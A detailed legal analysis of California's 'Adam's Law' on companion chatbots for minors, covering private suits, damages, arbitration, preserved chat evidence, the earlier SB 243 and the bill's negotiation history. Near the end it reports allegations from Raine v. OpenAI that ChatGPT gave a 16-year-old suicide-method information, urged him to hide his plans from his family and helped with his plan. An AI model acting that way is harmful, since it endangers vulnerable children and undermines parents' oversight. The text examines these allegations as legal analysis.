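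Courts should adapt the test for children by asking whether an ordinary child of the same age could cope. *Molien* and the jury instruction refer to an ordinary person, but a 13-year-old may be unable to cope with something that an adult could handle easily. California already uses roughly this approach to judge children's own carelessness, and the definition of covered harm in Adam's Law refers to "a reasonable child".

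Industry groups objected to that definition because children's resilience varies so widely, according to the Senate's privacy committee. The same difficulty will arise in private suits, especially when the child was already depressed. An operator could concede that the child suffered badly and still argue that an ordinary child would have coped. California's usual rule that a defendant must compensate an unusually vulnerable person for the full injury doesn't answer that argument, because it governs how much a defendant owes once it is liable, while the test for serious distress determines whether there is a claim. The family could reply that few ordinary 13-year-olds could cope with months of encouragement to distrust their parents.

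### Proving the cause

The child must have suffered the harm "as a result of" the violation. In injury cases, California courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct does not have to be the only cause. Bullying at school would not defeat a claim if the chatbot's replies also contributed substantially to the child's breakdown.

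The child must show that the violation caused the harm, not just that the chatbot did. Under paragraph 5, this means showing that reasonable measures would probably have stopped the damaging replies. Under paragraph 3, the violation may be easy to prove, but its effect may not be. If a session lasted 70 minutes and the damaging exchange came in the first ten, a one-hour limit would not have prevented it. A claim based on the limit would be far stronger if the child talked with the chatbot until four in the morning and harmed themselves at the end of the session.

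Two supporters of the bill, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective, asked for a rule from a New York bill under which a court would presume that a chatbot caused a child's self-harm if it had encouraged that conduct beforehand. The company could then try to prove otherwise. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary accepted that the presumption would help children prove their cases, but warned that it might make the courts appear to favour one side. The final law leaves out the presumption, so the burden of proof stays with the child.

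### Damages, fees and injunctions

A child who wins may obtain actual damages, reasonable attorney's fees and costs, an injunction or declaration, and any other relief the court thinks proper.

Actual damages compensate for losses that the child proves. They cover expenses such as therapy and presumably the distress itself, since Adam's Law sets a threshold for emotional harm. It sets no fixed amount for a violation, whereas SB 243 guarantees at least $1,000.

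The Assembly Committee on Judiciary explains that when more than one company contributed to the harm, California law allows the injured person to collect all of their economic damages from any one of them, but each company owes only its share of noneconomic damages, such as those for distress. If a jury assigned 70 percent of the fault to an app's operator and 30 percent to another company, the operator could have to pay the whole therapy bill but only 70 percent of the distress award.

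Lawyers' fees matter because many of these claims will be worth less than they cost to bring. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, and injury lawyers often take a share of the award instead of charging by the hour. A lawyer who takes a third of an $18,000 award receives $6,000. A contested case about a chatbot's safety testing could take 400 hours of work, worth $200,000 at $500 an hour, and few lawyers would accept it for $6,000. Adam's Law lets the court order the operator to pay a reasonable fee on top of the damages, which California judges normally calculate by starting from the hours worked and a reasonable hourly rate. Gonzalez expects this to make individual claims more attractive to lawyers.

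The fee provision also affects settlement, because an operator that fights a small claim for two years and loses may have to pay the child's lawyers and damages on top of its own lawyers. The law allows only the child to recover lawyers' fees, so a family that loses should not have to pay the operator's lawyers, though it might owe ordinary court costs such as filing fees.

A California judge may refuse to award costs, including attorney's fees, if the winner recovers an amount that a simpler "limited" case could have produced, currently up to $35,000. In *Chavez v. City of Los Angeles* (2010), a police officer won $11,500 for retaliation at work and asked for about $871,000 in fees. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to award none. If the same rule applies to Adam's Law, where a family with modest losses files could affect whether it recovers its fees. A family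 that also wins a permanent injunction has a good argument for fees, because a court generally cannot grant one in a limited case.

Under this law, a harmed child can seek an injunction, which a district attorney cannot do. For example, a child injured by a faulty crisis protocol could ask the court to make the operator fix it, which would also protect other users.

A parent who sues for a child cannot settle without a judge's approval. In California, the time limit for a child's claim generally does not start until the child turns 18. It is then two years for personal injuries or three years for liability under a statute. Courts have not decided which limit applies here, but under either one a child harmed at 13 could sue at 19. A court would probably still treat that plaintiff as "a child", even if the operator objected, because the law protects people who were children when they used the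 chatbot and were harmed.

### Whether punitive damages are available

Punitive damages punish a defendant and can far exceed the plaintiff's loss. The final text of Adam's Law does not mention them, though earlier versions did.

A child could seek punitive damages under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, which allows them for breaches of obligations that do not arise from a contract. The plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company is liable for punitive damages over an employee's malice only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it, approved it afterwards or knowingly employed a dangerous person.

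In *Commodore Home Systems v. Superior Court* (1982), the California Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under an employment discrimination statute that did not mention them. It reasoned that a person suing under a statute can seek all the usual forms of relief unless legislators intended otherwise. The child could add that Adam's Law permits "any other relief the court deems proper" and adds its remedies to those available under other laws.

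The operator would argue that legislators did intend otherwise, because they removed an express reference to punitive damages from the bill. It could also cite *Brewer v. Premier Golf Properties* (2008), in which an appeals court refused punitive damages for violations of California's rules on meal breaks and wage statements because those rules created new rights with their own remedies. Legislators who had just removed punitive damages would hardly have meant to restore them through the catch-all phrase.

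The operator has the better argument, mainly because legislators deleted the reference to section 3294. The child's best response is that the reference was unnecessary because section 3294 already applied, but legislators do not usually bargain over words that have no effect. A family has a better chance of winning punitive damages on a negligence or product liability claim, which the cumulative-remedies clause allows it to bring in the same lawsuit. Evidence that executives released a chatbot after learning that it encouraged children to harm themselves would support punitive damages on that claim, even if the court decided that Adam's Law does not allow them.

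### When the child has died

Section 21816(b) allows a suit by a child, or by a parent or guardian "acting on behalf of that child", but does not mention death.

On a narrow reading, a bereaved family has no claim under the section. An operator would argue that nobody can act on behalf of a child who has died, and that legislators would have named estates if they had wanted to include them. It could point to section 21812.5 of the same law, which does refer to a child user who "has died".

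But California's general rule is that a person's legal claims survive their death unless a statute provides otherwise. A child who suffered serious distress or injured themselves before dying already had a claim, so the child's estate or heir, usually the parents, should be able to pursue it as a survival claim. This reading is more convincing because Adam's Law contains nothing that displaces the general rule.

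The value of a survival claim depends partly on when the family sues. Survival damages traditionally excluded the child's pain and suffering, which may be most of the loss in these cases. A temporary California rule, which legislators extended in 2025, allows damages for pain and suffering in suits filed before January 1, 2030. Without another extension, families who sue later could recover little beyond expenses from before the death and any punitive damages the child could have won.

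Section 21816(b) compensates only the child's harm, so parents would have to seek damages for their own losses through a wrongful-death claim, where they might use the violation of Adam's Law to help prove negligence.

### Class actions and arbitration

In a class action, one or more people sue on behalf of a large group with similar claims. Adam's Law does not forbid class actions, and some violations would suit them. For example, if an operator disabled the session limit for every child in California, a court could decide once, for the whole group, whether that violated paragraph 3.

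A class action would be difficult because each child would have to prove an actual injury, its cause and, in many cases, serious emotional distress. In *City of San Jose v. Superior Court* (1974), the California Supreme Court rejected a class action by landowners near an airport, partly because aircraft noise had affected each property differently. Children's mental health and family lives vary at least as much. The "per child" wording of the financial threshold also shows that legislators expected each child to have a substantial loss.

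A class action might succeed for a narrow group, such as children who each lost more than $1,000 through the same sales prompt. Lawyers could also ask a court to decide for the whole group only whether the defendant violated the law, and leave each child's harm for separate trials. Families are more likely to file individual suits for psychological injuries, and California courts can assign those suits to one judge when they raise the same issues. The families can then share documents and expert witnesses even though their children's injuries differ.

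Arbitration could keep some of these claims out of court. Operators often require users to agree to private arbitration and give up class actions. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary considered a ban on contracts that waive or burden liability under the law, but thought it probably unnecessary because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that defeat public policy. That reasoning applies better to a clause that cancels the child's rights than to one that moves the dispute to arbitration. Federal law also protects arbitration clauses from state rules that single them out, so an express ban might not have blocked these clauses.

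Children have a stronger defence in ordinary contract law. In California, a person can usually cancel a contract they made as a minor, before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts* (2024), an appeals court let a minor who had played an online game avoid the company's arbitration clause this way. A child who sues a chatbot operator could do the same, though they would probably have to give up the account.

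Operators could respond by asking for an arbitrator, instead of a judge, to decide whether the child validly cancelled the contract. The federal appeals court in Chicago accepted that argument in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), about a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11, but California courts need not follow that decision.

An operator could also rely on the parent's agreement. A parent must link an account to change a child's default settings, and the operator could put an arbitration clause in the terms for that account. In *Doyle v. Giuliucci* (1965), the California Supreme Court held a child to an arbitration clause in a health plan that her father had arranged, stressing that parents need to be able to obtain medical care for their children. The need for a chatbot is much weaker, so a court has good reason not to extend the case to chatbots, though it could.

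### Preserved conversations as evidence

A family's case will usually begin with the child's conversations with the chatbot, which can show what the child disclosed, how the chatbot replied and how long the exchanges lasted. Section 21812.5 requires an operator to keep some of these conversations for at least three years and forbids it to delete the child's account during that time.

An operator's duty to keep a conversation begins only after it gives notice of an imminent threat or learns of a death or serious self-harm. This leaves a gap, because an operator may respond to an imminent threat by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. An operator that does only this could argue that it has not "provided notice" and need not keep the conversation unless it later learns of a death or serious self-harm.

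The duty also covers only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. An operator could keep a suicidal exchange and delete the months of romantic messages that preceded it. A family would want both, because the earlier messages may explain the later ones. The family or its lawyer should therefore write to the operator quickly and ask it to keep everything. Once a lawsuit is likely, the ordinary rules of civil procedure require a company to preserve relevant evidence, and section 21812.5 also protects the account during that period.

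A three-year retention period may also be too short. A child harmed at 13 may have about seven years to sue, and by then an operator that had no warning of a lawsuit could lawfully have deleted the records.

Parents can see their child's chatbot conversations without waiting for a lawsuit. Section 21812.5 preserves their right to request a child's personal information under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. A business covered by the act normally has 45 days to respond and can extend the deadline once. If the family can open the child's account, exporting the chats from it is faster.

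The July draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed would have made operators delete a child's conversations within 48 hours by default. That would have protected the child's privacy, but a parent who discovered a problem a week later might have found the conversations already deleted. The final law instead turns off the chatbot's memory between conversations, which does not require the operator to erase its own records.

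The family can use the conversations to prove what the chatbot wrote, but will need test results, complaints and internal messages from the operator to prove that its safeguards were unreasonable. A court can order the operator to hand these over during discovery. If the operator destroys evidence it should have kept, the judge can impose penalties or tell the jury that it may assume the evidence was unfavourable. The family cannot sue for damages over the missing records, because a violation of section 21812.5 gives a child no private claim. In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court also refused to recognise a separate claim against an opponent who destroys evidence.

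### The bar on private UCL claims

Section 21816(c) bars families from basing a UCL claim on Adam's Law. This makes little difference to seriously injured children, because private plaintiffs could never recover damages under the UCL. They can obtain only injunctions and the return of money or property, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property.

The bar in section 21816(c) matters more to children with small losses. Without it, a child whom a chatbot had persuaded to spend $200 could have sued under the UCL to get the money back, and a lawyer could have brought a class action for thousands of such children. Neither suit would have had to meet the $1,000 threshold that limits the private claim.

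A family that had lost money or property could still bring a UCL claim against a chatbot operator based on false advertising or on a violation of another statute, including SB 243. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that overlapping private claims would invite duplicative suits and that the bill had no way to offset one award against another. But California courts do not let a person collect twice for the same loss, so a child who brought several claims over one therapy bill could recover its cost only once.

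### An invented case

The following case is invented. In August 2027, a chatbot simulates a romance with a 15-year-old girl for four weeks and discourages her from telling an adult. She spends $400 on virtual gifts for it. By the time her parents find the messages, she has stopped eating with the family and refuses to go to school. Her therapy costs $18,000.

The age signal from the girl's phone showed that she was between 13 and 15, and the operator allows children, so it owed her the duties in section 21812(d), which had begun the previous month.

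Her lawyer would start with paragraph 5. Simulated romance is one of the fourteen outputs. Which entry covers the secrecy depends on what the chatbot told her to hide. If it told her to hide her distress from her mother, the entry on discouraging a child from sharing "health or safety concerns" applies. If it told her only to keep the relationship private, the entry on encouraging a child to conceal her use fits better. The gifts count if the chatbot presented them as necessary to keep the relationship going, but not if buying them was entirely her own idea.

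To prove a violation, the lawyer must also show that the operator's measures were unreasonable. The girl would have a strong case if the operator had tested its chatbot for sexual content but never for romance with teenage accounts. If it had tested for romance, blocked almost all of it and missed some unusual slang, she might lose on paragraph 5.

She has an easier argument under paragraph 3. A four-week romance suggests that the chatbot remembered her from day to day, and an operator must turn memory off by default for a 15-year-old. If no parent had turned it on, the operator broke a strict duty. The operator might reply that she had simply reopened an old conversation each day. The law does not treat that as memory for users aged 16 and over, provided the operator does not use the stored chats to build a lasting profile, but it makes no such exception for younger children. She would still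 need to show that the memory contributed to the harm, perhaps because the chatbot used what she had confided to deepen her attachment.

The $400 alone is below the financial threshold, but adding the therapy brings the total to $18,400, well above it. The operator would object that therapy is a consequence of emotional harm, and that counting it as financial harm would let any family avoid the test of serious distress by booking a few sessions. This is a serious objection, so the girl's safer course is to prove serious emotional distress. Her refusal to go to school and her need for long treatment are good evidence of it. If she proves it, the court should include the therapy in her actual damages. It would probably include the $400 too, although the operator could argue that each kind of harm must meet its own threshold.

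The parents probably paid for the therapy, and in California a claim for a child's medical costs ordinarily belongs to the parents. Courts have let the child recover these costs when a parent sues on the child's behalf and gives up their own claim, so the lawyer should state that choice explicitly. The family could also ask for a refund of the gifts, since a minor can usually cancel a purchase. A refund would reduce the damages by $400.

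If the jury added $30,000 for distress, the girl would receive $48,400, and the operator would also owe her lawyer's reasonable fee. If it added only $10,000, she would receive $28,400. That is below the $35,000 limit, so the judge might refuse the fee unless she had also won a permanent injunction. So even an operator with a weak defence has a reason to contest the distress award, and the girl's lawyer has a reason to document her distress thoroughly.

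## The 2025 chatbot law and the bargaining over the liability clause

A child whose injury does not meet the thresholds in Adam's Law may still have a claim under SB 243, which California passed a year earlier. Under Section 22605 of that law, in the text at LegiScan, any person, adult or child, who "suffers injury in fact" because an operator violated the law can sue. A plaintiff who wins receives an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs.

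### Injury in fact and the $1,000 minimum

SB 243 does not define injury in fact. Federal courts use the phrase to decide who may bring a case, and the California Supreme Court gave it the same meaning in *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), a UCL case about locks falsely labelled as made in the United States. The injury must be concrete, affect the person suing, and be actual or imminent. Unlike the UCL, SB 243 does not also require a loss of money or property, so emotional harm should be enough.

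A user who merely discovers that an operator never published its suicide protocol has probably suffered no injury. A teenager who tells a chatbot that he wants to die, gets no referral to a crisis line and spends the night in a panic has a much better case, even if he recovers within days. Under Adam's Law, however, a court might not treat that distress as serious.

The $1,000 minimum helps people whose losses are small or hard to price. For one violation, someone who proves a $400 loss receives $1,000, while someone with $18,000 in therapy bills receives $18,000. If the second person proves 30 violations, the minimum rises to $30,000, which is more than the bills.

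The number of violations can therefore decide the award, and SB 243 leaves open how to count them. The suicide protocol rule requires an operator to prevent its chatbot "from engaging with users" unless it maintains a protocol. A family could argue that every conversation held without a protocol was a separate violation. The operator would answer that lacking a protocol was a single violation toward each user. The family's reading is closer to the text because the rule forbids the engagement itself, but a judge may be reluctant to let the award grow with each conversation.

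If 50,000 injured users each suffered just one violation, they would together be owed at least $50 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue drew attention because it might produce large damages claims. But each user would have to show that the violation caused an injury, which makes a class action harder.

### What Adam's Law removes from SB 243

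Adam's Law deletes only the subdivision on users whom the operator knows to be minors. Its three rules required an AI disclosure, a break reminder every three hours and reasonable measures against sexually explicit output. The rest of SB 243 stays in force:

- the notice that a chatbot is artificial, where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
- the suicide and self-harm protocol for all users, which the operator must also describe on its website
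- a warning to users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
- from July 1, 2027, an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on crisis referrals and protocols
- the right to sue under section 22605.

A child can sue under both laws where their duties overlap. Suppose that in September 2027 an operator has no crisis protocol, and a 15-year-old has three conversations about suicide with its chatbot. If she suffers serious emotional distress and needs $6,000 of treatment, she can claim the $6,000 under either law, but can collect it only once. If her distress is real but not serious, and she has no bills, she can recover nothing under Adam's Law but $1,000 under SB 243, or $3,000 if each conversation counts as a violation.

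A child has no such fallback for the rules that Adam's Law deletes. From July 2027, a child who never receives an AI notice must meet the new law's harm thresholds, and no minimum award applies. In exchange, companies owe children stricter duties, including time limits and memory settings that SB 243 did not require.

Adam's Law may impose a narrower duty on sexual content than SB 243 did. SB 243 used a federal definition of sexually explicit conduct, and covered both images of it and messages telling a minor to engage in it. Adam's Law covers "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material. Under California's definition, obscene matter must be patently offensive and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, so some ordinary pornography falls outside it. An operator whose chatbot showed a 16-year-old an explicit image of adults would have a defence that was not available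 under SB 243. The ban on romantic interest would cover some of these cases, but only where the chatbot also expressed romantic interest in the child.

### The first half of 2027

According to the text on GovBuddy, the three rules lapse on January 1, 2027 and their replacements take effect on July 1, which leaves 181 days with neither in force.

The old rules protected only users whom an operator knew to be minors. They end on January 1, which is unfortunate timing because devices begin collecting ages that same day for the signal that will let operators know which users are minors.

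Age assurance may also be weaker than it looks during those months. An operator can avoid determining ages if it gives all users the protections "afforded to children" under sections 21812(d) and 21813. Those sections give children no protections until July, so an operator could choose that option in January and argue that it had nothing to apply. A prosecutor might reply that the option incorporates the protections as written, whatever their start date, but that reading would apply them to adults six months before children were entitled to them.

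SB 300 could have closed the gap. Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote SB 243 and led the work on Adam's Law, wanted to keep the three rules and strengthen the last one. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) shows that the bill would have required operators to prevent sexually explicit material, in text as well as images, rather than only take reasonable measures against it. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), and it cleared its last Assembly committee 13 to 0. On August 30, Assembly Member Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. SB 300 died the next day, at the deadline for passing ordinary bills.

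It is still unclear whether the second law amending SB 243 that Tobey and colleagues mention restores the deleted protections. According to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026), Newsom enacted 13 bills on children's online safety in the same package. The local news site DanvilleSanRamon describes about half of them, including a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16 and a revision of the age-checking rules. None of the laws it describes restores the protections, but another law in the package could. If two bills from one session amend the same section in conflicting ways, California generally follows the one with the higher chapter number. Adam's Law is chapter 190, so the three deleted rules in section 22602 would remain in force only if a higher-numbered law reproduced them.

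Its practical effect may be small, because an operator has little reason to remove working safeguards six months before it must provide stricter ones. But if an operator did switch off break reminders in February 2027, a child harmed as a result would have no claim under either chatbot statute for the missing reminders. The family would have to rely on older law, such as negligence. Section 21817 would not help, because it preserves duties that exist in other law, and the duty to provide break reminders would no longer exist.

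The deletion could also affect children harmed in 2026. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), the California Supreme Court restated the rule that a claim based entirely on a statute ends if legislators repeal the statute before final judgment, unless they preserve existing claims. Adam's Law has no such saving clause. An operator could therefore ask a court to dismiss a claim over a reminder it failed to give in 2026, even if the family had already sued.

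The family could respond that section 22605 remains in force and that legislators moved the deleted duties into a stricter law. Courts treat a rule as continuous when legislators repeal it and re-enact it at once. The six-month delay and the differences between the old and new duties weaken that argument. A family suing over events in 2026 would be safer also relying on the suicide protocol, where the facts allow, because that rule never lapses.

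### From the veto to a new bill

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, and the same day vetoed a tougher bill, AB 1064 by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes AB 1064 as a ban on making companion chatbots available to children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions, among other things.

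That standard depended on what the product might do, so an operator would have broken the law if a harmful reply remained foreseeable, however carefully it had tested its chatbot. Language models produce varied and sometimes unexpected replies, so few operators could have been confident of complying. In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill might unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. He promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026.

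In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure instead. It covered age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to its contents and to a company helping to write its own regulation. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of loopholes and "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold.

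Business groups also preferred to work through the Legislature. In an April 14 letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction and praised a process that included every interested party. SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill, AB 2023, started from the ballot measure's framework.

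### How the liability clause changed

The Senate and Assembly committees' summaries show the clause at two earlier stages.

| Term | March text with April amendments | June 25 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per negligent violation, $15,000 per intentional one | The same amounts, multiplied by the number of children | As in June |
| Punitive damages | For prosecutors and children | For prosecutors and children | No mention |
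| Injunctions for prosecutors | Any listed prosecutor | Any listed prosecutor | Attorney General only |
| Missed AI notices | Each one a violation | Each one a violation | No such rule |
| Forbidden outputs | Measures that prevent them | Measures that prevent them | Reasonable measures to prevent them |
| Violations a child can sue over | Any | Any | First five paragraphs of section 21812(d) |
| Harm a child must show | Actual harm | Actual harm | Actual harm, above $1,000 if financial and serious if emotional |
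| Private UCL claims | No stated bar | No stated bar | Barred |

Multiplying the public penalties by the number of children made them much larger. In the earlier example of notifications carelessly left on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty for a single violation would have been $5,000 under the April formula and $50 million under the June draft. A prosecutor could have argued under the April wording that each child's account was a separate violation, but the June draft made that argument unnecessary.

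Legislators narrowed the private claim only in the last two weeks before the bill passed. LegiScan records amendments on August 17 and August 28, and both houses approved the final text on August 31. The amendments removed punitive damages, added both harm thresholds and let children sue over only five groups of duties. The deletion from SB 243 also seems to date from August, since the Assembly privacy committee's July summary does not mention it.

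These changes moved much of the law's deterrent force from families to prosecutors, who kept the full penalty formula.

### The missing duty of care

Adam's Law does not impose a general duty of care, which would require operators to act reasonably toward children who use their chatbots. Such a duty would let a family sue over a danger that the law's specific duties do not cover. Under the final text, a family must either show that the danger falls under one of those duties or bring an ordinary negligence claim and persuade the court that the operator owed the child a duty.

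The duty in section 21812(a) to reduce the risks found in a risk assessment comes closest. Suppose a chatbot encourages children to attempt dangerous stunts. That output is not clearly on the list of fourteen, because a stunt is not self-harm in the usual sense. If the operator's assessment had identified the risk and the operator did nothing, a prosecutor could seek penalties, but an injured child could not sue under this section.

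The duty also applies only if the assessment identified the risk. An operator that never looked for stunts could argue that it had no identified risk to mitigate. The prosecutor would answer that section 21812(a) also requires the assessment to be comprehensive, and that this one was not.

The law's text requires reasonable measures only against particular outputs, and only where the user is a child. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader law that makes companies liable whenever they do too little to stop their chatbots from damaging users' mental health.

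### What each side wanted

The chamber's coalition called the liability rules excessively punitive. It objected that prosecutors could win punitive damages without proving harm and that a series of missed notices could count as multiple violations. The final law meets both objections. The coalition also argued that the ban on attempts to "diagnose or treat" a child did not distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith conversation, so operators could not tell what would make them liable. Legislators kept the ban, but an operator can now comply by taking reasonable measures.

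Another dispute concerned flattery. The June draft prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those that validated a user's preferences to increase engagement and were likely to impair the user's judgement. The coalition found the term pejorative and subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called it too vague to comply with. The final text bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which is easier to understand but still leaves a jury to decide what counts as excessive.

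TechNet's main complaint was overlap with SB 243. It told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 243 had only just come into force, so legislators had no evidence on whether it worked. It also said operators would face two sets of notices, two crisis protocols and two standards for sexual content, with no rule on which prevailed. Committee staff suggested that Padilla align the two laws. The August deletion removes the conflicts over notices to known minors and sexual content. The two crisis protocols and the two private claims remain.

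TechNet's case is stronger on notices than on crisis protocols. An operator could reasonably wonder whether a reminder every three hours satisfied a duty to remind "periodically". Adam's Law requires more of a crisis protocol than SB 243 does, but an operator can write one protocol that satisfies both.

The trade group also objected to fixed time limits and other defaults. It argued that the limits would apply to a 17-year-old using an assistant for school work, because the definition of a companion chatbot covers general-purpose systems. Legislators kept the limits. They also replaced a ban on notifications during the night and school hours with a default that turns off all notifications. This broadened the strict duties whose breach is easiest for a child to prove, even as the claim narrowed.

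Child-safety groups disagreed about whether the bill went far enough. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy supported it, arguing that companies that profit from minors should answer for the harm they cause. It considered the right to sue one of the bill's essential safeguards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis listed the Children's Advocacy Institute as an opponent. By July, the institute would support the bill if it were amended, and with Parent Collective it asked for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship, modelled on a New York bill. CFT, a teachers' union, made a similar request.

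The final law gives them part of this. It bans simulated romantic interest, claims of a special understanding of the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, none of which appeared in the committee's summary of the June draft. It does not ban friendship itself, so a chatbot that only calls itself a child's friend would probably not break paragraph 5. A family would have to show that the friendship involved one of the listed behaviours.

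Padilla said he aimed to build on SB 243 while leaving room for innovation. The authors' press release on the California Senate's site described the private claim as a remedy for families harmed by failures in crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and limits on harmful outputs. It omitted the usage reminders and AI notices, which a child can also sue over.

OpenAI eventually supported the law, though a year earlier it had favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Forlini reports that Ann O'Leary, one of its policy executives, worked with the bill's authors in negotiations that sometimes grew tense. The company said its role was to explain how current models work and how they differ from social media. It said chatbots have no endless scroll and that, according to its data, most teenagers use them for specific projects. O'Leary said the law would set the standard for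 young people's safety with AI.

According to an OpenAI spokesperson, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved. Forlini attributes one change to Anthropic, saying that the company, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of having to comply. The final definition of an operator does exempt companies from most duties if they bar children, which the June draft did not. The age assurance duties would still apply to Anthropic if its chatbot meets the definition.

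The other concessions are harder to trace. The Senate's privacy committee requested the $5,000 and $15,000 penalties, but Forlini's source would not disclose which points the companies fought over most. The chamber's coalition had publicly attacked punitive damages and had an obvious interest in their removal, but that does not establish who persuaded legislators to remove them or what the legislators received in return.

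## Raine v. OpenAI and the ChatGPT injury suits

Adam's Law does not cover Adam Raine's death, because he died more than two years before its main duties begin in July 2027. His parents are suing OpenAI under older rules on negligence and defective products, as are more than thirty other people and families who blame ChatGPT for a death or injury. Families will still need those rules after Adam's Law takes effect for losses it does not cover, such as a parent's loss of a child's companionship.

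### What the Raines allege

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their lawyers replaced it that October with Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the source of the allegations below. OpenAI disputes the family's account, and no court has decided whether it is true.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and saying he found the thought of suicide calming. ChatGPT replied sympathetically and kept the conversation going. From January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods, and it continued the conversation even after he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to discover his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep them hidden. He died on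 April 11, 2025, aged 16, a few hours after ChatGPT helped him with his plan in their last conversation.

Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The system never ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

The family blames OpenAI's product decisions. Early versions of ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model to give users who brought up self-harm space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. It continued to block requests for copyrighted material, which the family cites as proof that it could have blocked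 these conversations too.

The complaint gives two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. If OpenAI had already dropped the rule by then, it could not have protected him, but if the rule lasted until February 2025, its removal might explain why his use rose so sharply afterwards.

### The seven claims

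The Raines are suing three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. They make seven claims.

The first claim is that ChatGPT had a defective design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff can prove this in one of two ways. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines argue that nobody expects a homework assistant to befriend a teenager and then encourage his suicide. The other is to show that the design caused the injury, in which case OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

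The second claim is that OpenAI failed to warn users of dangers it knew about, such as emotional dependence and safety features that weaken in long conversations. The Raines say a warning would have led them to monitor or stop Adam's use.

The third and fourth claims allege that the same design and lack of warnings were negligent. The family must therefore show that OpenAI was careless, for example by cutting months of safety testing to release GPT-4o sooner.

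The fifth claim, under the UCL, could lead to an injunction and perhaps a refund, since Adam paid for a ChatGPT subscription. The claim does not depend on Adam's Law, so that law's bar on private UCL claims does not affect it.

The last two claims are a wrongful-death claim for the parents' losses and a survival claim for Adam's losses. The family also wants punitive damages, arguing that OpenAI consciously disregarded the safety of minors.

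### OpenAI's defence

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about improvements it hoped to make, including changes to how it blocked content and how users reached emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

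OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is weaker than its argument about causation. A manufacturer is generally responsible for misuse it could foresee, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without permission. The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, although the family can reply that a referral does little good if the same system then helps with the plan.

OpenAI also argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Strict product liability applies only to products, so if the court agreed, the families would lose their strict liability claims over design and warnings but could still sue for negligence. In 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge managing California's coordinated social media cases, dismissed the product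 liability claims but let a negligence claim proceed.

The families answer that they object to design decisions, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety. That argument works best for features OpenAI chose for every user, such as memory or the rule against ending a conversation. It is harder to apply to a single sentence that ChatGPT wrote for one person.

### Where the case stands

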